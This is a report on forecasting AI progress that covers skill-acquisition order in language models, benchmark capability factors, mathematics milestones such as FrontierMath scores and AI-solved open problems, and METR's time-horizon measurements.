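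Even the best question had only 6% of the maximum value, so most of the uncertainty would remain whatever the answer. The comparison was also somewhat lopsided, because the interviewers were looking for informative questions, while platform users tend to pick ones that interest them.

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions. McCaslin and colleagues are cautious about this difference because the groups were small and all the experts were highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The method also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write. FRI has since opened part of the exercise to the public through *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting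 platform Metaculus that pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative indicators.

The trial measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, and Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate this. Someone who says an event would move them from 5% to 13% might move to 30% when they see it on the news, or might explain it away. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking how much forecasters actually move once the first questions resolve in 2030.

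## Experiments on the order in which language models acquire skills

Cremer and Whittlestone used judgement to draw their arrows, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did to choose their probabilities. With language models, researchers can sometimes measure a dependency instead. The most direct way is to train one model with a supposed prerequisite and another without it, then compare how quickly they learn the later skill. Researchers also track the order in which skills appear during ordinary training and compare the scores of finished models.

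### Training with and without a prerequisite

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines arrows between skills in a way that experiments can test. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an even mixture of A and B needs no more data in total to learn B than it would if trained on B alone. This test is demanding because only half of the mixture trains B directly. The arrow marks a soft prerequisite, since the model can also learn B without A.

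One experiment used puzzles that assign values to letters in a chain, such as r = 1, y = not r, b = not y, and ask for the value of one letter. A small model with 125 million parameters (weights) learned to find the third letter in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained equally on the first three letters than when it trained only on the third. It therefore needed only about a fifth as many examples of the third letter. The table shows this result with three others. Loss measures error on text that the model did not see in training.

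| Skill to learn | Skills added to the training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Third letter in the chain | First and second letters | Same loss in 35.9% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | Tens digit | Same loss in 32% fewer steps |
| Writing questions in Spanish | Writing questions in English, answering questions in both languages | 4.1% lower loss after the same number of steps |
| Identifying the stance a text takes | Matching texts | 11% lower loss after the same number of steps |

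The addition result is odd because people don't need the tens digit to work out the ones digit. Someone drawing the map by hand would probably have left that arrow out. Learning one skill can help a network learn another even when people don't use the first to do the second.

As on Cremer and Whittlestone's map, the number of arrows depends on how researchers define the skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4% of all possible arrows when they sorted one collection of instructions by type, meaning nearly every type helped every other, but only 3.9% when they sorted legal texts by source. Only groupings between these extremes give a useful order, such as another collection, sorted by task, that had 42.7%.

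### Skills that arrive in order without helping each other

A network can learn even unrelated skills in a strict sequence. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. One task appeared ten times as often as the other, but the rare task took only about twice as long to learn. The network began to improve rapidly on the rare task just as it finished learning the common one. The researchers call this pattern the domino effect.

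The cause lies in the training method. In its simplest form, the method moves every parameter by the same small amount, up or down, whichever reduces the total error. The common task contributes most of the error at first, so it settles nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned it, the rare task settles them instead. Ziming Liu and colleagues summarise this in an equation:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀),

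where u_i is the part of skill i still to learn (1 at the start, 0 at the end), p_i is how often the skill appears, η is the overall speed of learning and N₀ stands for wasted effort. With frequencies of 1 and 0.1 and no waste, the common skill starts with 91% of the progress and the rare one with 9%. When the common skill is complete, the rare one gets all of it.

A second experiment shows how to tell this apart from a real dependency. The researchers trained the network on three tasks at once: whether bits 1 and 2 held an odd number of 1s, the same for bits 3 and 4, and the same for all four bits. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it had mastered the two-bit tasks. It might have been combining their answers, or it might have learned the four-bit task later only because that task was harder. So the researchers replaced the four-bit task with an equally hard one on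 bits 5 to 8, where the two-bit answers are no help. The network learned the replacement much later, which is good evidence that it had been using the two-bit answers.

If the dependencies are known, an extended version of the equation can simulate learning curves. Forecasters would like to infer the dependencies from the curves, but Ziming Liu and colleagues call that problem extremely challenging and leave it unsolved.

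### The order in larger models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for an order in which real language models acquire skills. They used 91 tasks to test copies saved during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running". The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", chained simple tasks together. The researchers counted a task as acquired when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed level, which was 80% in the main comparison.

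The models acquired skills in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, grammatical changes and translation, with harder tasks and many of the chained ones at the end. Rank correlations between pairs of models, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The agreement held even between models trained on quite different data. However, it weakened substantially when the researchers counted a task as acquired once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, since a weak model can do that early while still performing the task badly.

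In 54 of 76 cases, including ties, the chained task came no earlier than either of its parts. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that performs two steps independently needs about 89% accuracy on each to get both right 80% of the time, so the chain will usually pass 80% after the parts do. The other 22 cases are more informative because they show that passing the separate tests was not a hard prerequisite. The chained task came before one of its parts in 19 of them and before both in the other three, which all involved giving the first letter of a word.

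Emmy Liu and colleagues could also predict how a model's accuracy on a chained task would develop without testing it on that task, by using other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. Their predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The errors were considerably larger when they used only simple tasks. This could be a practical forecasting method, but it relies on similarity between tasks, whether or not one task enables another.

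Some researchers have begun to change what models learn first. *Logic Before Language*, a 2026 paper, trains models on formal derivations before any language, and reports that this helps them acquire skills afterwards. Changing the training order comes closer to testing whether one skill is a prerequisite for another than observing an ordinary training run does.

### How to extract a common capability factor

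Comparing finished models is much cheaper than training new ones. An analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales the columns to have the same average and spread. The analyst then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If all the weights are positive, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and this sum measures the common capability factor.

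If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the factor's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular effort setting). The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and if every pair had exactly that correlation, the component would explain 81%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain only 8%.

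Other studies also find a large general factor, though the share of the variation in scores it explains depends on the models, benchmarks and statistical method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half on a broader collection with many missing scores. In people, psychologists typically attribute 40% to 60% of the variation in mental test scores to general intelligence.

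Part of the leading factor reflects when models were released. Newer models are better at most things, so a table that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, on a measure that counts only variation the benchmarks have in common. The size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no drop.

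### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which by mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The paper fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values whose predicted scores came closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about release dates or computing power.

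Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. The paper gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. GPT-5's is 2.65, for a predicted score of 93%. Epoch AI uses more convenient numbers in its public index, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

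The formula does not make success on one benchmark depend on success on another. It still produces a sequence, because as the ability of the best models rises, they pass 50% on the benchmarks in order of difficulty. The dates alone therefore do not show that success on an easy mathematics test enabled success on a hard one.

The order can also depend on the score threshold. A model reaches a score of s when its ability is D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Suppose a second benchmark has a difficulty of 0.8 and a slope of 3. Models reach 50% on WinoGrande first, at an ability of 0, compared with 0.8 for the second benchmark. But they reach 80% on the second benchmark first, at an ability of 1.26, compared with 1.39 for WinoGrande, because scores on the second benchmark rise more steeply. Forecasters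 using the same data and formula could therefore predict opposite orders if they chose different thresholds.

### Where models depart from the factor

The formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on average on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of its errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

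Epoch AI found the same contrast when it looked for a second component in the benchmark data. Models that scored high on this component were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

The main factor may reflect one deep ability that improves performance on everything, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much alike in either case, but the forecasts would differ. If one ability drives everything, a milestone nobody is working on should still arrive as models improve. If developers have to pay for each ability separately, the order of milestones depends on where they spend their money. Epoch AI treats Claudiness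 as weak evidence for separate abilities, and heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

Zhu tested whether the remaining structure helps with prediction by hiding four benchmarks of professional and agent work, one at a time, and predicting each from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage of the three factors reversed with another family of statistical methods, although those methods fitted the data less well. It is therefore unclear how much a forecaster gains by using more than one number.

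### Sudden jumps in task scores

Scores on a single task are less regular than averages over many benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes emergent abilities as ones that small models lack and that appear suddenly above a certain size or amount of training computation. Scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise well above it, so a forecaster who looked only at the smaller models would have no trend to extend.

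In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric may create these jumps. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps, and a model gets credit only if it gets all ten right.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on each step can improve steadily while the final score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A smoother metric, such as the probability the model gives to each correct step, would show progress much earlier.

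The choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces irregular behaviour without eliminating it. Many milestones are also all-or-nothing. For example, a proof with one wrong step is invalid. The date of the jump therefore still matters for these milestones, even if a smoother metric would have given some warning of it.

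Developers can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as they add data and computation, and they would like to use that loss to estimate scores on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow a predictable curve. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or jumped.

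Details of the test and the choice of models also affected whether a trend appeared. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another that offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared over a wider range. Lourie and colleagues therefore describe their result as a judgment of current practice, which better measurement might improve.

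The training data may matter most. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds closely to capability across models of different sizes and designs if they are trained on the same data. AI companies change their data often, so a curve fitted to one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Correlation, order and intervention

A correlation between two skills across finished models is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because it would appear if either skill enabled the other or if developers simply improved both. Tables of scores are more useful for finding exceptions, since a single model that clearly has skill B but lacks skill A refutes the claim that B requires A. An unusually low correlation also casts doubt on dependence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing short programs and a hard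 test of general knowledge. Few models had scores on both tests, but a forecaster should still hesitate to treat either skill as a step toward the other.

Training order can rule out more, since a skill that appears first cannot have needed one that appears later. But the domino effect shows that even a perfectly regular sequence may reflect only how often each skill comes up in the data. Similar orders across many models do not prove that one skill depends on another either, because most models learn from similar text, in which the same skills are common.

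Of these methods, only intervention distinguishes a skill that helps a model learn another from one that the model merely learns earlier. It usually establishes a soft prerequisite for one kind of network and one set of data. Establishing a hard prerequisite would require ruling out every other way to learn the later skill. *Rewriting History* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with single facts. Adding documents relevant to a fact to a model's training data made the model more likely to learn it, and removing them made it less likely. But some models still learned the fact after the removal, and others failed to learn it despite the additions.

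Cost is the other obstacle. Chen and colleagues could train a model for every pair of skills because their models were small and their skills narrow. To test in the same way whether research mathematics depends on olympiad mathematics, a company would have to train a leading model twice, once with olympiad-style problems and once without.

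## Mathematics: from olympiad problems to open conjectures

No company has published such an experiment, but forecasters can compare the dates on which AI reached mathematical milestones with the dates people expected. In July 2025, AI models reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. By the summer of 2026, the best models could solve about 90% of a set of research-level problems whose authors knew the answers. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This last milestone came 14 months after the first. Most forecasters had predicted the order correctly, but many had expected that gap to be a decade or more.

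### A bet on olympiad gold

IMO contestants write proofs for six problems over two days. Each proof earns up to 7 points, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, looked for an event they would predict differently because of their views of AI progress, and settled on an AI winning gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave this an 8% chance and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. A forecasting tournament later in 2022 also produced low probabilities.

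In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, earning 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed.

The two had bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so the gold earned Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit of credit. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. By this rule, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano thought a smaller adjustment would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Both had also considered gold unlikely.

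The bet provides little evidence about trend extrapolation because both forecasts were judgements of difficulty. Christiano wrote beforehand that "we have ~no trend to extrapolate". There was no series of olympiad scores to extend, and theorem proving had attracted little investment. He called the forecast a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. If he had generated it by extending a curve of past scores to a gold medal in 2030, gold in 2025 would have counted against the method.

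One commenter on the bet, a former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition, considered each type of problem separately. The commenter pointed out that existing programs could probably solve most geometry problems by algebra. Gold would then require solving the easiest combinatorics (counting) problem and one or two problems in algebra or number theory. The commenter thought AI would probably be able to solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024, which made gold look much more likely than 8%. This reasoning was a better guide than either bettor's number, although the commenter was imagining dedicated solvers and the models that won gold were general-purpose language models.

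The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that in 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Szegedy extrapolated from computers surpassing people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Colleagues took the prediction for a joke because it rested on two data points, but it now looks conservative.

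### What gold added to earlier results

By the summer of 2025 forecasters had much more evidence, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals were no great surprise. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems that AI solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than ones AI had solved before, and the sixth was much harder. Epoch AI saw the real gain in reliability, because the models produced five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission each.

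This is convincing about the difficulty of the problems, but the score was still higher than Epoch AI had expected. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI estimated a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold, but only a 60% chance that any general-purpose language model would solve three problems. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest, or find a creative solution to any problem. The models solved problem 3, which was of medium difficulty that year.

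Medals are also a poor measure of progress. The gold cutoff depends on how the human contestants do, so an AI of constant ability could win gold one year and miss it the next. In three of the previous ten years, four complete solutions were enough for gold.

### FrontierMath scores against the forecasts

FrontierMath is a better scale because its problems do not change every year. Epoch AI launched it in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. At the time, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. The roughly 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate level to problems that need a specialist. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the chance of guessing it is less than 1%. In 2025, mathematicians including Yang-Hui He added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that can take experts weeks to solve.

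FRI, which developed conditional trees, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how high the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 would go. The panel has 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They answered in mid-2025, when the record stated in the question was 19%. The forecasts in the table come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and the results come from Todd.

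| Date | Median expert | Median member of the public | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | |

The first miss was modest, since the score still fell between 23% and 41%, a range to which the typical expert had given even odds. The later forecasts were much too low. The typical expert gave only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before that deadline.

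Trend extrapolation could have done better, depending on the curve used. The best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. A straight line through those points rises 2 percentage points a month. An S-curve instead assumes that the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), rise steadily. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index implies such a curve if ability grows at a constant rate.

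| | Score at the end of 2025 | Date of reaching 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | About 38% | Spring 2028 |
| S-curve | Over 50% | October 2026 |
| Actual | 40% | By September 2026 |

The straight line was closer for the first few months, but the S-curve was far closer after that. The S-curve's accuracy was partly luck. A score of 1% is about three problems, and if the 2024 model had solved six, the curve would have reached 94% in January 2027.

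According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, Epoch AI also corrected 135 of the test's problems and removed 12 in June 2026, which raised scores generally. LEAP's rules call for a rerun on the original problems after such a change, so the official result may be lower than 94%.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and later explained having overlooked that on such a curve a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Some panelists did reason from trends. One noted that scores on MATH, an older benchmark, had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and expected 70% to 80% or more on FrontierMath by 2028. Others thought the fastest progress was over, or doubted that language models would ever manage advanced mathematics, which one mathematician said "requires a high degree of conceptual creativity".

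By October 2025 the best models had reached only about 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which was supposed to stay hard for longer than the lower tiers. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's model scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Models had scored higher on the easier tiers for most of the way, but Tier 4 did not lag by years.

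### Forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027, and the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054.

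The wording of LEAP's question makes these numbers hard to judge. The question resolves to yes only if the Clay Institute reports a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve to no, even though AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026. The 10% forecast will then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, although AI did what the question was meant to measure. The 2030 forecast is a fairer test, but it still allows little time for checking, since the institute took about seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

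The superforecaster Dan Mayland found and used this rule. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He wasn't sure whether benchmark scores were a useful guide. His forecast was influenced most by a January 2025 remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press coverage later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and his estimate was about two months early, though OpenAI solved it first. On this question, inside knowledge of one project was more useful than a trend or a list of prerequisites.

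### New insight as a separate capability

Many of the experts who gave low probabilities accepted that AI was getting better at problems with known answers, but thought that famous open problems also required new insight, which they saw as a separate capability. One mathematician on the panel observed that known techniques can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon, while mathematicians can spend whole careers on Millennium problems. Another expert said that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. If new insight is a strict prerequisite and has no trend of its own, forecasters can't use rising FrontierMath scores to predict when AI will meet it.

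Todd attributed the 7% forecast partly to this supposed gap and partly to not expecting FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. Someone who expects a score of 32% at the end of 2026 will probably give a low forecast for 2027 whether or not they assume a gap, so the dependency explains only part of the error.

AI settled at least seven well-known questions between May and November 2026. Yang-Hui He lists the first five.

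| Month | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about distances between points in a plane | Counterexample |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed | Counterexample in three or more dimensions |
| August | Whether every group, a basic structure in algebra, is "sofic" (finite systems can approximate it) | A group that is not |
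| August | Whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | It does |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | The equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems | Proof |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Proof, found with AI |

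The first result came in May 2026, while Tier 4 scores were still rising. If new insight means whatever it takes to settle questions like these, then AI did not gain it years after mastering set problems.

Open problems are still harder for AI than problems with known answers. In 2026 Epoch AI added a collection of 49 open problems to FrontierMath, and by the autumn AI had solved ten of them (20%), five with human help, compared with about 90% of Tier 4. The gap need not mean that open problems require a separate capability. A problem stays open only if the people who tried it failed, so open problems should be harder on average. AI solved problems at every level of importance, and its success rate did not fall steadily as importance rose, though the numbers are small. It solved 6 of the 22 problems that mathematicians had rated "moderately interesting", 2 of 18 "solid results", 1 of 6 "major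 advances" and 1 of 3 "breakthroughs".

A defender of the gap could narrow the claim to say that AI finds examples but does not develop new ideas. The first five results fit this fairly well, since each problem can be settled by giving a single example, such as a map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. For the unit distance problem, the model applied existing methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem's field had rarely used.

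The two later proofs fit less well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, the zeros of a certain function, so no single example could prove it.

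People also contributed some of the insight. Mathematicians who knew what to ask prompted nearly all the results that Yang-Hui He discusses. The mathematician Will Sawin found a better proof after the unit distance result. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* recounts a dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

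People also dispute whether OpenAI's proof solved the right version of the Navier-Stokes problem, because it lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. A forecast that required this harder version would have resolved only ten weeks later.

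### Understanding as a further step

Many mathematicians accept that AI can solve major problems but deny that this is the main goal. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which argues that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6 illustrates their concern. Mathematicians are still trying to digest the papers, which Yang-Hui He says range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong.

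Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that one mathematician compared the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison fits the medallists' argument because Deep Blue won without showing how people play chess, and a proof can likewise settle a question without helping anyone understand it.

The ability to pose good new problems might be a milestone, though understanding is too vague to be one. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed a half-joking standard for this in 2023, the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. An AI passes if, without human steering, it produces a conjecture that people can state precisely and that is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. By Yang-Hui He's account, no major conjecture has passed. The nearest was "murmurations", an unexpected pattern in data about elliptic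 curves that he and three colleagues found with the help of machine learning. Number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the test because people steered the search.

Some of He's colleagues think AI can never be creative enough to pose a great conjecture. He himself is neutral, but points out that solving open problems already takes creativity. A forecast that AI's first great conjecture is far off because posing problems is a separate capability relies on the same argument that failed for open problems. The argument could still be right this time, but it needs evidence beyond the absence of a trend.

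### From a benchmark score to a proof

Extrapolating benchmark scores could not have predicted these proofs by itself. The S-curve above reaches 94% on FrontierMath in October 2026, but an open problem is not on that scale. A forecaster would also have needed to estimate how much harder Navier–Stokes is than a Tier 4 problem. Models' failures cannot provide that estimate, because a problem that every model fails could be slightly or far beyond their ability.

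The number of attempts also matters, as the number of possible routes did in chess. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 1% chance of producing a solution and 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance. A benchmark of about 50 problems can't detect a success rate that low, because solving even one problem gives a score of 2%. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes. This calculation is only a rough guide, because agents that share ideas do not make independent attempts, but it shows why, as with AlphaGo, a forecaster would have needed to predict the developer's spending as well as its models' ability.

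Making many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can find the correct one. Computers can do this for formal proofs, so a trend in mathematics scores would be a poor guide to discoveries in a field where each idea takes months to test.

The simplest forecast would have assumed that famous open problems start to be solved at about the time models master benchmark problems. Combined with the S-curve, this assumption gives a date of about October 2026, which is very close to the actual date. But it is itself a claim about dependency, that open problems require little beyond more of the same ability. LEAP's experts disagreed about that claim, and benchmark scores could not settle it. The disagreement lasted almost until the proof. In June 2026, when models were already near 90% on Tier 4, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results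 that challenged AI's promise on fluid equations and suggested "a more human path forward".

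## METR's time horizon: extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

METR's time horizon measures AI by how long tasks take people. It has no upper limit, because people can always think of longer tasks, whereas FrontierMath scores stop at 100% and cannot show how much harder an open problem is than the hardest problems in the test. In March 2025 METR put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By September 2026 the horizon was about 40 hours, roughly eight times what that trend predicted. Forecasts based on the faster growth since 2024 came closer. Neither trend helped much in predicting the order of milestones, because AI can now do months of work on some software projects while failing shorter tasks that need judgement.

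### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The original version of its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take up to 30 seconds each. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours. One of these, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes about an hour. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems, which METR counts as eight hours each.

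The people who attempted the longer tasks were professionals with about five years of experience on average, and METR paid them bonuses for working quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no suitable timing.

Next, each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

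p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the time a person takes to do it. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

With natural logarithms, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1.

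| Time a person takes | Predicted success of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

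### From 50 minutes to a forecast

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons:

log h = a + b × d,

where d is a model's release date. The doubling time is (log 2)/b. Kwa and colleagues got 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction.

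In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of about three months using only models from 2024, but warned that a trend based on so few models was not robust. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR had suggested a range of three to five months based on six data points.

If the horizon starts at 50 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every T months, then after m months it is 50 × 2^(m/T) minutes. By December 2026, 21 months later, a seven-month doubling time gives three doublings and a horizon of 6.7 hours. A four-month doubling time gives 5.25 doublings and a horizon of about 32 hours. The table compares both forecasts with METR's later measurements and shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

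| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
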